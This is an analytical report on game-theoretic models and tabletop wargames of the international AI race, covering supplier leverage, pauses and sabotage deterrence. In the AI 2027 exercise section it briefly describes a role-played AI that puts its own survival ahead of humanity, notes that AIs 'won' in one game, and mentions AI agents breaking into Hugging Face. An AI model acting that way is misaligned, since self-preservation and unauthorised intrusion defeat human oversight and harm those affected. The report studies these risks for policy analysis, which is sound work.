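In the original model the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) allows for luck in a race between two states. If their scores are *k*₁ and *k*₂, the first state's chance of winning is 1/(1 + *e*^(−*m*(*k*₁ − *k*₂))), where *e* is now the mathematical constant 2.718 and *m* measures how decisive a lead is. A state that is 0.3 ahead wins 57 percent of the time when *m* is 1, 82 percent when it is 5 and 95 percent when it is 10. As *m* grows without limit, the model approaches the original.

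The effect of information depends on luck. States can relax if they learn they are far apart, but they cut corners to win if they learn they are close. In one example with strong enmity, Emery-Xu and colleagues find that public information is safer than private information when *m* is below about 6, and more dangerous above that.

Luck also gives a trailing team some influence. Extending the formula to three teams with scores of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4 gives the last team a 19 percent chance of winning when *m* is 5, but only 2 percent when *m* is 20. An analyst who expects a surprise breakthrough therefore has more reason to include a third country than one who expects the team with the biggest data centre to win.

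A state that loses the race can still cause an accident while testing its own system. Emery-Xu and colleagues model this by treating overall safety as a weighted average of the winner's and the loser's safety. They find that the race becomes more dangerous as the loser's share grows, because each state benefits less from its own precautions and so takes fewer. In the race between 0.9 and 0.6, the leader's safety is 0.3 and the runner-up may take no precautions. If it takes none and its share is a quarter, overall safety falls to 0.225 and the risk rises from 70 to 77.5 percent, even before either team adjusts its choice. A weak third developer's own accident risk may matter more than its chance of winning.

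More competitors can also make rules harder to enforce. *To regulate or not* (2019) models teams that divide each round's income in proportion to their speed, and a team that works unsafely earns nothing if it is caught. If unsafe teams work 1.5 times as fast, one unsafe team among two gets 60 percent of the income instead of 50. A 17 percent chance of detection cancels that gain. The chance needed rises to 22 percent with three teams and 27 percent with five. It would be higher still if the calculation included the cost of precautions or a prize for finishing first.

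### What a supplier changes

A supplier has no capability score of its own, but it can change the teams' scores. Suppose that losing access to a chipmaking machine lowers a team's capability by 0.1. If the supplier cuts off the runner-up, the capabilities are 0.9 and 0.5 and the risk falls from 70 to 60 percent. If it cuts off the leader, they are 0.8 and 0.6 and the risk rises to 80 percent. If it cuts off both, the lead is still 0.3 and the risk stays at 70 percent. The model doesn't include time, so it leaves out the extra time that a general slowdown would give safety researchers.

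Whether a cut-off hurts anyone depends on who else could supply the same thing. The Shapley–Shubik index, which Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik introduced in 1954 to measure voting power in committees, is a simple way to compare suppliers. An analyst lists every order in which the actors could agree to take part. In each order, the pivotal actor is the one whose agreement turns a group that cannot produce the chips into one that can. An actor's score is the share of orders in which it is pivotal.

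Suppose that making chips requires the agreement of the United States, the Netherlands and Taiwan. The three countries can agree in six orders. The last country to agree is always pivotal, and each country comes last in two of the six orders, so each scores 1/3.

Adding South Korea as a complete substitute for Taiwan makes four countries, which can agree in 24 possible orders. Taiwan is pivotal only if the United States and the Netherlands have already agreed and South Korea has not, which happens in two orders. By the same reasoning, South Korea is also pivotal in two. The United States and the Netherlands are each pivotal in ten.

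| What the chips require | United States | Netherlands | Taiwan | South Korea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, Netherlands and Taiwan | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| United States, Netherlands, and either Taiwan or South Korea | 5/12 | 5/12 | 1/12 | 1/12 |
| All four countries | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| United States and Netherlands only | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |

Taiwan loses three-quarters of its score when South Korea can replace it. Together the two Asian suppliers score 1/6, half of what Taiwan had alone. The other half of Taiwan's former score goes to the United States and the Netherlands, although neither has built anything new. If Taiwan and South Korea agreed to act as one, there would again be three indispensable parties, and the pair's score would return to 1/3. The two suppliers therefore have a reason to coordinate, and a buyer has a reason to offer one of them a separate deal.

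South Korea's score is three times as high in the third row as in the second, because in the third row it supplies something that Taiwan does not. This is closer to its actual position as a maker of memory chips. An analyst therefore needs to know whether a new supplier competes with an existing one or makes a different necessary part. In the last row, the United States can do without either Asian supplier.

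The index treats every order as equally likely, although Taiwan is very unlikely to wait for South Korea's decision before deciding whether to supply its military protector. It also ignores what a supplier would lose by refusing and the time needed to replace it. If South Korean factories could take over only from mid-2028, the first row would apply until then and the second afterwards. The scores can help an analyst rank suppliers for closer study, but they do not show what any supplier could demand.

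### Whether rivals would agree to pause

The teams in the race model can be careful, but they can't agree to slow down together. Later models include that option, mostly for two countries.

*A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two equal countries that choose between steady and accelerated development. The first to develop AGI gets *A* and the other gets *B*. If either accelerates, both suffer a shared loss. A steady country has a chance *x*, below one half, of beating an accelerating one. A country therefore gains by accelerating against a steady rival if (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) is greater than the shared loss.

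If *A* is 10, *B* is 4 and *x* is 0.3, the gain from accelerating is 1.2. With a shared loss of 0.8, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma: both accelerate, although both would do better if neither did. With a shared loss of 2, neither wants to accelerate unless it expects the other to, so restraint depends on each trusting the other to hold back.

Abraham and colleagues consider a version with many rounds, in which countries earn money from ordinary AI until AGI arrives. In the example with a cost of 0.8, if AGI has a 20 percent chance of arriving in each round and countries stick to their strategies, steady development is stable as long as it earns at least 0.1 more per round than accelerating against a steady rival. If the chance is 50 percent, it must earn at least 0.4 more. Governments that expect AGI soon are therefore harder to hold to an agreement.

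Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that a race to superintelligence is a trust problem from the start, because it could lead to war, loss of control or the end of democracy in the winning country. In their example, mutual restraint is worth 10 to each state and mutual racing is worth 1. A state that races alone gets 2, and one that holds back alone gets 0. (Their printed table reverses the last two values, which would make restraint the best choice whatever the rival did.)

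With these values, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than an 11 percent chance that its rival will too. Katzke and Futerman infer that inspections could support an agreement even if they were far from perfect. But if there are three possible racers, any one of them can spoil the agreement, and they decide independently, each state has to be at least 33 percent confident that each of the other two will hold back. With five, it has to be 58 percent confident in each of the other four. Countries that couldn't build superintelligence don't affect these figures.

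*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, May 2026) is the most detailed treatment of a moratorium between unequal states. In its model, a leader and a laggard can each pause or race, and a racing winner has a 15 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. Their choices depend on the capability gap, the advantage of winning, uncertainty about the technology, and the harm from losing control of a superintelligence. A safe win is worth 1, and the harm from losing control can be greater than that. In the original race model, by contrast, nothing is worse than losing to a bitter enemy.

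The formulas in the appendix give these results when the winner takes everything and uncertainty is low (0.1 on the model's scale).

| Cost of losing control | Equal states | One state leads by 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Both race | Both race |
| 2.5 | Both pause or both race, depending on trust | The leader pauses and the laggard races |
| 5 | Both pause or both race, depending on trust | Both pause |
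| 10 | Both pause | Both pause |

Roussel and colleagues call these outcomes Preemption (both race), Trust, Subversion (only the laggard races) and Safe Harmony (both pause). Greater uncertainty makes a pause easier. Doubling it from 0.1 to 0.2 lowers the cost at which equal states can agree to pause from 1.6 to about 0.8, and the cost at which they will pause without needing to trust each other from 8.9 to about 2.2.

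An analyst can include a supplier in this model by changing the gap between the two states. For example, a Dutch export ban might turn two equal states into a leader and a laggard 0.2 apart. With the cost set at 5, the ban would make a pause secure, but with the cost set at 2.5, it would rule out a mutual pause that the states might have reached by trusting each other, because the laggard would race whatever the leader did. The ban's effect could therefore depend heavily on how dangerous the two governments think superintelligence is.

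Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly see the danger, citing open letters, new safety institutes and polls. Much of this evidence comes from the United States and its allies, but the model requires both governments to be worried. President Trump's promise in September 2026 not to slow AI development is evidence against this. The preprint has not been peer-reviewed, and two of its authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. However, the preprint's formulas are easy to check, and a sceptic can enter a lower cost.

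Its results cover only two states. Roussel and colleagues expect that more players would leave less room for a moratorium, but they infer this from the original race model rather than calculating it. Abraham and colleagues also leave additional states and private companies to future work. Using a newer set of RAND models, Root (2026) finds in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* that risks which build up over time, such as misuse and proliferation, could create conditions for cooperation.

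### What the models leave out

In the original race model and the moratorium model, everyone chooses once, so neither can show whether an export ban takes effect before the race ends. Repeated games handle timing better. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), two players move one step per round if they work safely and 1.5 if they do not, over nine rounds on average. A player who is two steps behind a safe rival needs four unsafe rounds to draw level. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) extends the game to more than two companies. In both versions, though, only the winner loses its earnings in a setback, so the games are better suited to studying a failed product than a disaster that affects everyone.

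These models also leave out **coercion**, so no player can threaten, blackmail or attack another. Katzke and Futerman describe how a state might strike a rival's data centres or chip factories, but their table includes only cooperation and defection. The omission matters most for weak competitors. The team at 0.4 that changed nothing could be a country like Russia. If its sabotage lowered the leader from 0.9 to 0.7, the lead over the team at 0.6 would shrink to 0.1 and the risk would rise from 70 to 90 percent, even if the saboteur's own AI did not improve. Threats are easier to study in role-play.

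**Misperception** means having the wrong odds for a rival's capability, whereas players in these models may not know the capability but do know the correct odds. Emery-Xu and colleagues recount that in 1957 the US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles and could have hundreds by 1959. The United States built its own quickly. In 1961, when it had 40, it discovered that the Soviet Union had 4.

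A leader can increase the risk by either overestimating or underestimating its rival. When a leader at 0.9 correctly believes its rival is at 0.6, the risk is 70 percent. If it believes the rival is at 0.8, it chooses safety of 0.1 and the risk rises to 90 percent. If it believes the rival is at 0.4, it chooses safety of 0.5 and scores only 0.4. A rival that noticed could then win with safety just under 0.2, for a risk of slightly more than 80 percent.

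**Companies under state control** don't fit the models either, because each model has one decision-maker per team. Abraham and colleagues assume that governments guide their companies' choices, and Roussel and colleagues acknowledge leaving out the political contests inside each country. In the example scenario, the US government can block Anthropic's foreign sales but can't choose how the company trains its models.

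An analyst can run the calculation with both the company's preferred safety level and the government's. In the race between companies at 0.9 and 0.6, the leading company would choose a safety level of 0.3. If its government required 0.5, the runner-up could again win with safety just under 0.2, and the stricter rule would have made a disaster more likely. That result would change if the government could also restrain the runner-up, for example through a supplier that both companies need.

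## Playing out the scenario with separate teams

In a tabletop exercise, small teams act for governments and companies over several turns, and a facilitator decides what happens when their plans conflict. Participants bluff, make threats and misjudge their rivals, unlike the players in the race models.

### How a tabletop exercise runs

Before play starts, each team reads a brief on what its government or company wants, what it can do and what it knows. A turn covers a fixed period, such as six months. The teams negotiate, write down their moves and hand them in at the same time, so no team can wait to see what a rival does. At the end of the turn, everyone hears about the open moves. Only the facilitator and the team that made a secret move know about it, unless another team finds out.

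Suppose a turn covers the first half of 2027. The American team openly limits its best models to a few partners. The South Korean team fears being excluded and secretly plans to sell more memory to Chinese buyers. The facilitator judges that American intelligence has a one in three chance of noticing, so a roll of five or six on a die would reveal the plan. The die shows a two, so the American team doesn't learn of the plan and still trusts South Korea as a supplier when the next turn begins.

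A writer could invent the same episode, but would choose both the secret and the American response to it. In a role-play, the American players don't know the secret and may spend the next turn arguing with the Dutch. Role-play is therefore good at producing misunderstandings and coalitions that nobody planned, but it is a poor guide to how likely they are, because each run follows only one path, which depends on the players and the dice.

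Formats vary in length. In a decision game, players spend an hour or two answering questions about a situation, and their answers usually don't affect what happens next. This is an easy way to learn which options officials would consider. A tabletop exercise takes an afternoon or a day, which is usually all that senior officials can spare. A full-scale wargame can last more than a week and take a year to prepare.

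### Intelligence Rising

Gruetzemacher and colleagues give the fullest account of a tabletop exercise on AI competition. They cover 43 games of Intelligence Rising, which three facilitators ran for a total of almost 200 hours between September 2020 and July 2024. Most games had 8 to 12 players, in teams of two or three.

Two of the four teams play the United States and China, and the other two play technology companies, such as Microsoft or Tencent. Each turn represents about two years. In a turn, a team chooses up to two policy actions, which it describes in its own words, and divides its research effort among AI projects. It can keep either choice secret.

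Research moves a team up a technology tree, a chart of which discoveries make others possible. One branch covers language and models of the world, and the other covers AI that learns by trial and error in increasingly complex settings. The fourth and highest level is AI that would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. New products cause problems, and teams can use actions to reduce them.

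Each team has a budget and scores for soft, hard and cyber power, which affect whether its policy actions succeed. A state can win through AI or by building up one of these powers. The rules also include conditions under which everyone loses.

Companies usually sided with their home governments. Players for the Chinese government and the Chinese company often spent most of their turns at the same table, although the facilitators had presented them as separate teams. American companies also tended to side with their government, but they often wanted favours in return, such as lighter regulation, and went behind its back much more often than the Chinese company did.

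Often, several teams reached the most advanced AI in the final turn. The facilitator then rolled separately for the safety of each system, and one unsafe system was enough to cause a bad ending. If each system had an 80 percent chance of being safe, the chance that all were safe would be 64 percent with two systems and 51 percent with three.

In quite a few games, the side that was about to lose attacked. A government and its company usually acted together, for example by hacking the leader's project to stop it or steal the results. The facilitators also found it surprisingly common for one bloc to lead in AI research while the other led in cyber power. This combination makes theft attractive and feasible, and an analyst who ranks countries on a single scale would miss it.

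Teams rarely agreed to slow down AI development or pursue it jointly. When they did agree, the facilitator could ask each team in secret whether it would comply, and usually at least one team with a large research programme cheated. No team delayed releasing the most advanced AI because of immediate safety concerns, although the facilitator offered that choice in almost every game.

The rules may have encouraged some of these results.

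| Result | Rule or design choice that may have contributed |
|---|---|
| Chinese companies act as one with their government | An American government that wants to nationalise a company must pass extra checks, such as opposition in Congress |
| Governments react too late | The designers made companies race ahead unless governments act early, and made AI advance faster than they expected in reality |
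| Cutting the supply of chips slows AI but does not stop it | Taiwan is a target with no team of its own |

The study has other weaknesses. The three facilitators helped design the game, decided the results of players' moves and co-wrote the study. They regularly exchanged lessons, so their impressions are not independent. They completed documentation forms for only 17 of the 43 games and relied partly on memory for the rest.

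At least 39 games included people working in or training for AI development or governance, and five took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, where concern about AI risk is common. Britain hosted 21 games, the United States seven, and Asia only one, in Singapore. Many players were more comfortable playing Western actors than Chinese ones, so the close partnership between Beijing and its companies in the games partly reflects how Western players imagine China.

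### Teams that neither build nor govern AI

In early trials, described in a footnote, the designers experimented with teams for actors that could neither build advanced AI nor directly govern its development. Those teams had very few moves and tended not to affect the course of the game much. This is the most important finding for an analyst who wants to add countries. If it holds in general, the Netherlands and Taiwan could go back to being background actors in the example scenario.

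The evidence is thin, though. The trials date from the game's free-form period, which ended in 2019, so they are not among the 43 games. The footnote does not name the actors, give the number of trials or explain how the designers judged the effect.

The game had no fixed structure at the time, so the number of moves depended on what players thought of and what the facilitator accepted. A team playing a newspaper might well run out of ideas. A Dutch team could stop ASML's technicians from servicing machines in China, but that would matter only if the facilitator knew how much Chinese factories depend on the technicians.

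The structured version would probably have understated a supplier's influence too. It combined researchers, data and compute in one research score, so a chip supplier had nothing specific to withhold. The designers later added a separate mechanism for compute at a participant's request.

Another reason for doubt is that no team played Taiwan in the later games. In about a third of the most recent ones, China seized TSMC's factories because it needed compute, and this set American companies back significantly. Without a team, Taiwan could not ask for protection in advance, offer chips to both sides or threaten to disable the factories, so the games could not show whether its decisions would have mattered.

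Gruetzemacher and colleagues think more actors might have only a marginal effect in reality, because a few companies and states hold so much power over AI. They still recommend a larger wargame with many more actors where possible. Until someone runs one, the footnote is best read as a warning against adding teams that have nothing to do.

### Governments that cannot test the model

A different kind of exercise can show the difficult decisions that governments without a frontier developer may still face. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes three sessions for senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France. RAND Europe developed them with the UK AI Security Institute and Mila, a Canadian research institute. In each session, 15 to 20 officials played members of one Cabinet.

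In the crisis, criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional frontier model with government backing, for large-scale cyberattacks. The officials had no reliable way to test the model, so they had to depend on the developer's possibly biased account of its risks. Acting against the developer would also have meant admitting that the state had backed a dangerous product.

In the second turn, a competitor released an equally capable open-weight model with few safeguards. Influence over FlowGPT's developer was no longer enough to contain the threat.

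Officials spent part of the time debating whether the attacks amounted to a national crisis. They concluded that governments should agree on thresholds beforehand, build their own capacity to evaluate models and review how exposed their critical infrastructure is. They also found international negotiations too slow to help during the crisis.

This format shows what a government lacks, but not how others would respond to it. No team played Washington, the developer or the criminals, and the open-weight release was scripted. RAND uses a similar design for American exercises, in which all the players sit on one National Security Council committee and advise the president. Intelligence Rising does show how rivals respond to one another, but two or three people have to represent a whole government, so it shows less of what a government lacks.

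An analyst can give the teams different information. In the example scenario, the Dutch team would receive only the developer's statement about a new model. The British team would also receive its institute's test results and could decide whether to share them. Only the facilitator would know how dangerous the model is.

### The AI 2027 exercise

*AI 2027* is a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which superhuman AI arrives by the end of 2027. In the group's tabletop exercise, players start partway through a similar story and choose what happens next. In *AI 2027 Tabletop Exercise*, the Montréal community for AI safety, ethics, and governance advertises a version that starts in January 2028, when a leading American company has just built an AI that works like a remote employee. The roles include the US government, the company's leadership, its safety team, China, and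 the press and public.

Another player takes the role of the AI. In *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, Adler recalls taking that role in a game with about a dozen people. Others played the president and his chief of staff, and one man represented everyone working on AI safety. Each 30-minute round stood for a few months. Dice determined the AI's values, and Adler's character had to put its own survival ahead of what was right for humanity. As he points out, a human player cannot plan like a superintelligence, so the game may understate what such a system could do.

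The example scenario treats AI systems as tools. But it assumes fast progress, and OpenAI's agents had already broken into Hugging Face in July 2026. The facilitator could therefore prepare a role for AI systems and introduce it if a developer loses control of one.

Most public information about the results comes from individual players. One player described two games. In one, a worried and competent US government led the effort to pause, and the pause held. In the other, China led the effort but had nothing to offer the United States, which was ahead and unwilling to compromise, and the AIs won. Two games are far too few to show that only Washington can lead a pause, but they suggest that an analyst should try more than one government in that role.

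Sentient Futures' *AGI Animals Wargame* gives some further evidence about weak teams. In September 2025, 19 leaders of the animal welfare movement met in Warsaw for a four-round adaptation of the AI 2027 exercise. They played governments, AI developers, advocates, funders, food companies and the media. The great powers' decisions repeatedly overrode the advocates' campaigns, and the game ended close to a world war. An earlier run of the animal welfare version also ended in escalation between the United States and China.

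The EU got some results because it had a market and a scarce product to bargain with, while the advocates, who had little besides persuasion, achieved much less. When the EU refused imports of Chinese chicken from automated farms, China offered a cage-free version to get into the market. After the United States tightened its chip controls, China made a deal with the EU for chip components. Neither move prevented the final escalation. This was one short game, based on a starting scenario that the organisers call amateur, and it was about animal welfare rather than the balance of power.

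### Giving each team the right powers

*Thoughts on AI Safety Megagame Design* criticises a game called The Endgame for treating very different factions alike. Teams of three played OpenAI, the US government, "Capital" and "The Public", as if all four took the same kinds of action in the same amount of time. As a remedy, the piece proposes first sorting factions into categories, such as states, which could include the EU, Russia and the Gulf states.

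Each country's team needs at least one move it can make without another team's permission. The move also needs a delay and a drawback, or the team will use it whenever it can. This table suggests moves for six countries or groups in the example scenario, which has six turns of six months each. The delays are estimates that engineers and trade officials should correct.

| Team | Move it can make alone | When it takes effect | What it risks |
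|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | Stop ASML from servicing machines in China | After two turns | Chinese curbs on minerals |
| Taiwan | Limit exports of processors | After one turn | Its military protection |
| South Korea | Withhold memory from chosen buyers | After one turn | Tariffs and loss of American models |
| United Arab Emirates | Open its existing data centres to new customers | After one turn | American licences for more processors |
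| European Union | Restrict a model in its market | After one turn | Withdrawal of other products |
| Russia | Sabotage a data centre | At once | Retaliation |

The two-year turns of Intelligence Rising would be too long here, because a cut-off that takes effect in a day and one that takes 18 months would both fall within a single turn. The scenario would also be over before the second turn ended.

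The number of actions each team gets also matters. If the United States, China and these six teams each get two policy actions a turn, the six control 12 of the 16 actions and might dominate the game simply because they are numerous. Giving the two rivals three actions each and everyone else one would reduce their share to half. The facilitator can also let a team pass, as real governments often do.

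Players tend to know more about AI than real ministers do, so a brief can bar a team playing a government from acting on the risk of superintelligence until an event such as a serious cyberattack has made its Cabinet take notice.

The facilitator should write down in advance how to resolve the most important moves. In a comment on *Thoughts on AI Safety Megagame Design*, someone who had played both The Endgame and an AI Futures exercise complained that the facilitators' hurried rulings limited what creative strategies could achieve. The player found the two about equally instructive, although the AI Futures exercise took more than six hours and The Endgame took an hour and a half. Extra playing time may therefore help less than better preparation.

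### Merging and splitting teams

The eight governments, OpenAI, Anthropic, Nvidia and a shared role for Chinese developers would make 12 teams. With two players each, that is 24 people, and one facilitator would struggle to keep track of them all.

Actors with similar moves and aims can share a team, unless the plan could fail because one agrees and another refuses. The facilitator can play any actor that has a decision to make in only one or two turns. France, for instance, could enter when it meets the condition on the reserve list.

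Players in Intelligence Rising merged companies with their governments unprompted, so the facilitator needs to take more care to keep companies separate. The facilitator can seat them apart from their governments and collect a company's orders before its government speaks to it. Each company also needs an aim that conflicts with its government's. For example, Nvidia could win by reaching a sales target in China, while the American team wins by keeping the best processors out of China. To represent a state veto, the facilitator can let the American team cancel Anthropic's foreign sales but not choose its training runs.

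If a company and its government still submit compatible orders in every trial run, the analyst can probably merge them. But the analyst should first check whether the company's brief gave it any reason to disagree.

Sometimes one actor should become two teams. The AI 2027 exercise separates a company's leadership from its safety team, which makes sense if the outcome could depend on a dispute between them. It also makes sense to split the US government if the Commerce Department and the Pentagon might want different things.

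### Running the game with and without a team

To find out what a Dutch team adds, the analyst runs some games with one and some without. In the games without it, the facilitator keeps Dutch policy as it is in the baseline. The other briefs, the rules and the length of a turn stay the same. The analyst should randomly assign each player to only one version, because people learn from the first game.

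A third version would test the footnote directly by letting the Dutch team make speeches and proposals but giving it no power over exports. If results change only when the team can stop ASML's exports and servicing, the early finding was probably about teams without useful moves. If they change in neither case, the Netherlands may belong in the background. The analyst has to set the strength of the export ban before seeing any results, because any country would look important if its team had a strong enough move.

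Such comparisons take many runs. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten exercises, with 119 participants in total, about a virus that AI had helped to create. With groups of that size, ten runs with a Dutch team and ten without would require about 240 people.

Even 20 runs might not settle the question. Suppose the crisis ends in an attack in six of the ten games with the Dutch team and three of the ten without it. If the team made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least that large in the same direction about 18 percent of the time. Analysts with fewer runs should look at how decisions change as well as how games end. If the Chinese team stockpiles spare parts in every game with a Dutch team and in none without, that is some evidence that the Dutch team affects China's decisions, even if the endings are all different.

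A cheaper option is to stop one game just before the Dutch decision, save the position and play on from there twice, using the same dice rolls each time. The players will know more the second time, so this works better for finding possible effects than for measuring them.

### AI systems as players

Language models could make repeated runs much cheaper. *Snow Globe Multi-Player AI System* (Brennan, Grunspan and colleagues, 2025) describes software from In-Q-Tel, a technology investor for American intelligence agencies, that can play allies or adversaries, decide results and run whole games without people. In an April 2025 game with the CIA, six people worked with AI assistants, and three-quarters of those who answered a survey said their assistant had suggested a course of action they had not considered. The survey supports using AI to advise a team, but gives little evidence about whether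 AI can stand in for a government.

The choice of model can distort the outcome. In earlier tests, the small model Mistral 7B often leaned towards negotiation even when its character should have done otherwise. The larger GPT-3.5 did this less. If most players negotiated too readily, a country with something to trade would look more influential than it is. Both models are now old and newer ones may behave differently, but each still needs to be checked for this bias.

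Other projects have used AI to play a rival. The National Security Institute's *Playing the Adversary* (2026) describes a November 2025 test in which NATO defence attachés faced an off-the-shelf AI system in an imaginary Arctic crisis, to see whether the system could behave credibly as a state. In *AGI Multi Agent Alignment Simulation*, four AI companies compete for compute and money, each played by its own model, so Claude acts for Anthropic and GPT for OpenAI. Claude's choices are poor evidence of what Anthropic would do, because Claude takes no part in the board's decisions.

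For now, AI players are most useful before the human games start. A few hundred automated runs can show that a rule lets South Korea win every time by withholding memory chips in the first turn, or that the Emirati team never has a reason to act. The analyst should repeat the runs with a different model in each seat and distrust any result that depends on which model is playing.

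## Testing whether the added actors change the advice

A game with twelve teams usually produces a more interesting story than a game with two, but both may support the same advice. To find out which actors matter to the reader's decision, the analyst can return to the two-rival baseline and add the other actors one at a time.

### The one-at-a-time test

The analyst keeps the speed of AI progress, the frontier premium and the months in which new models appear the same as in the baseline. They then turn one fixed assumption, such as Dutch export policy, into a decision that the United States and China can respond to.

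The analyst records whether the outcome, its likelihood, or the recommended action changes. The analyst then resets Dutch policy to its baseline before adding the next actor.

The example scenario has ten actors besides the United States and China, counting the four company roles. Testing each one alone takes ten runs. Testing every pair would take another 45, and testing all possible combinations would take 1,023 in total. In most pairs, the two actors have little to do with each other, so the analyst can limit the second round to pairs in which one actor could replace, provoke or reinforce the other.

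Testing actors one at a time can miss pairs that matter only together. Suppose Chinese developers can rent processors in either Malaysia or the United Arab Emirates. If one country turns them away, they move to the other, so neither refusal alone changes anything. An analyst who stopped after the single tests would drop both countries from the analysis, although the developers would lose their foreign processors if both refused.

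An actor that changes none of the three things, either alone or paired with another actor in a plausible way, goes back to being part of the setting. If an actor changes only the likelihood of an outcome, a probability can usually represent it, and it doesn't need its own team. The analyst should decide beforehand how large a change must be to count, because a shift from 30 to 31 percent is no reason to keep an actor.

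### When a supplier reverses the advice

This example uses hypothetical payoffs. Washington is choosing between tight and looser export controls, and tight controls work well only if a key foreign supplier complies.

| Policy | Supplier complies | Supplier does not comply |
|---|---|---|
| Tight controls | 6 | 2 |
| Looser controls | 4 | 4 |

If the chance of non-compliance is *q*, tight controls are worth 6(1 − *q*) + 2*q*, or 6 − 4*q*. Their value is 4.8 when *q* is 30 percent and 3.2 when it is 70 percent. The advice changes once *q* passes 50 percent, because tight controls are then worth less than the alternative, which is worth 4. This change cannot appear in the two-rival baseline, which assumes compliance and therefore sets *q* at zero, so tight controls are always better by 6 to 4.

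The analyst only needs to judge whether *q* is above or below the break-even point, which depends on the payoffs. If looser controls were worth 5, the advice would change at *q* = 25 percent.

Two suppliers that could each undermine the controls can together reverse advice that neither would reverse alone. Suppose each has a 40 percent chance of not complying. With only one of them in the analysis, tight controls are worth 4.4 and remain the better choice. With both, if they decide independently, both comply only 36 percent of the time, and the value of tight controls falls to 3.44, which reverses the advice. If the two would always make the same choice, the value stays at 4.4 and the advice doesn't change. The analyst therefore has to know whether the two governments would respond to the same pressures, as well as how likely each is to refuse.

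Treating the supplier as an actor can also reveal a better policy than either of the original two. Suppose the supplier has a 60 percent chance of not complying, which makes tight controls worth 3.6. If compensation costing 0.5 would lower that chance to 20 percent, tight controls with compensation would be worth 4.7. Washington may also do better by asking the supplier before choosing a policy. If the chance of non-compliance is 50 percent, both original policies are worth 4, but if Washington could learn the supplier's answer first, it would get 6 half the time and 4 the other half, for an average of 5.

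### Export controls

The table applies the test to a recommendation that the United States tighten its controls on chips and chipmaking machines. All the entries are judgements.

| Actor added | Decision that could matter | Effect on the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | Let ASML keep servicing machines in China | Get Dutch agreement before announcing new rules |
| Japan | Sell equipment that other countries withhold | Negotiate with Japan and the Netherlands together |
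| Malaysia | Overlook the re-export of processors | Spend more on enforcement |
| United Arab Emirates | Rent processors to Chinese developers | Attach conditions on customers to chip licences |
| France | Develop a better model of its own | None, so France stays on the reserve list |

Malaysia was not among the eleven candidates in the original screening, but smuggling on the scale that Epoch AI estimates is a reason to consider it. Smuggled chips are hard to find later because they may leave no trace in financial or supply-chain records, as Barnett (2026) notes in *The Closing Window*. Barnett considers new chips, which come from a few factories, much easier to track than chips that companies have already sold. That is a reason to shift some of the enforcement effort from the last port to the first sale.

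Customs checks cannot catch a Chinese developer that rents processors in a foreign data centre, such as one in Abu Dhabi, because the developer never imports them. Somebody has to check who the customers are and what they are running, which takes the cooperation of the data centre's owner and probably of the host government.

There is still a good case for the baseline's advice. Few countries make the essential equipment, and most of them depend on the United States for military protection or processors. The Dutch government has already given way to American pressure once. The chance of non-compliance may therefore be well below the break-even point.

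There may be no break-even point. If leaky controls were worth 4.5 in the example rather than 2, they would beat looser controls whatever the supplier did. China's small share of the world's AI compute, despite the smuggling, suggests that imperfect controls still have some effect, although lower private investment may partly explain that small share.

The advice to keep the present controls probably still holds. The advice to tighten them is less secure because it requires new decisions by the Dutch and Japanese governments, which could refuse. A scenario with only the United States and China leaves out that possibility.

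### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). If a state makes an aggressive bid for dominance through AI, its rivals sabotage the project before it succeeds. The threat of sabotage should deter the state from making the bid.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, give the clearest example of what should trigger sabotage, an "intelligence recursion" in which AI systems do all the research needed to build their successors. They recommend increasingly serious measures, so that a government can show its alarm before it does major damage. They also argue that governments could carry out the threat, because frontier data centres are too large and hot to hide easily and most AI companies have lax security.

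Much of the debate considers only two players. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, Wildeford and Delaney assume for simplicity that the United States leads and China makes the threats. Their objections to mutual sabotage include unclear red lines and the difficulty of seeing what a rival is doing, and adding actors affects both.

AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* points out that a government can miss a real advance, or mistake normal activity for a threat and sabotage it needlessly. Suppose a government has a 60 percent chance of noticing real recursive self-improvement and a 5 percent chance each year of a false alarm. If three such governments watch independently, the chance that none of them notices falls from 40 to about 6 percent, but the chance of at least one false alarm in a year rises from 5 to 14 percent. If any of them can strike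 alone, a strike requires only enough evidence to convince the most nervous government.

A state's allies may notice a recursion before its rivals do. British officials, for example, might see signs in their pre-release tests that Beijing misses. Hendrycks and Khoja expect even allies to be gravely concerned about a recursion, since they would suffer too if humans lost control of it. British officials would then have to decide whether to protest privately, go public or keep quiet, a decision that the two-rival baseline leaves out.

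Each government may prefer to leave the strike to another, a problem game theorists call the volunteer's dilemma. Suppose that stopping the project is worth 4 to every government able to stop it, and that striking reduces the striker's payoff by 1. A single government would certainly strike. With two, each hopes the other will act, and in the symmetric equilibrium the chance that neither strikes is about 6 percent. With three, the chance that none strikes is 12.5 percent. Adding actors can therefore produce both more false alarms and more hesitation when the alarm is real.

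The governments also differ in what they want. Karl Mueller, a contributor to *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), suggests that China might be content to let American companies develop artificial general intelligence first, then copy their work and use the technology better. Sabotage would then be counterproductive for China. Russia has less chance of catching up by copying. Hendrycks and Khoja themselves warn that a country with a weak AI programme, like Russia, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their models.

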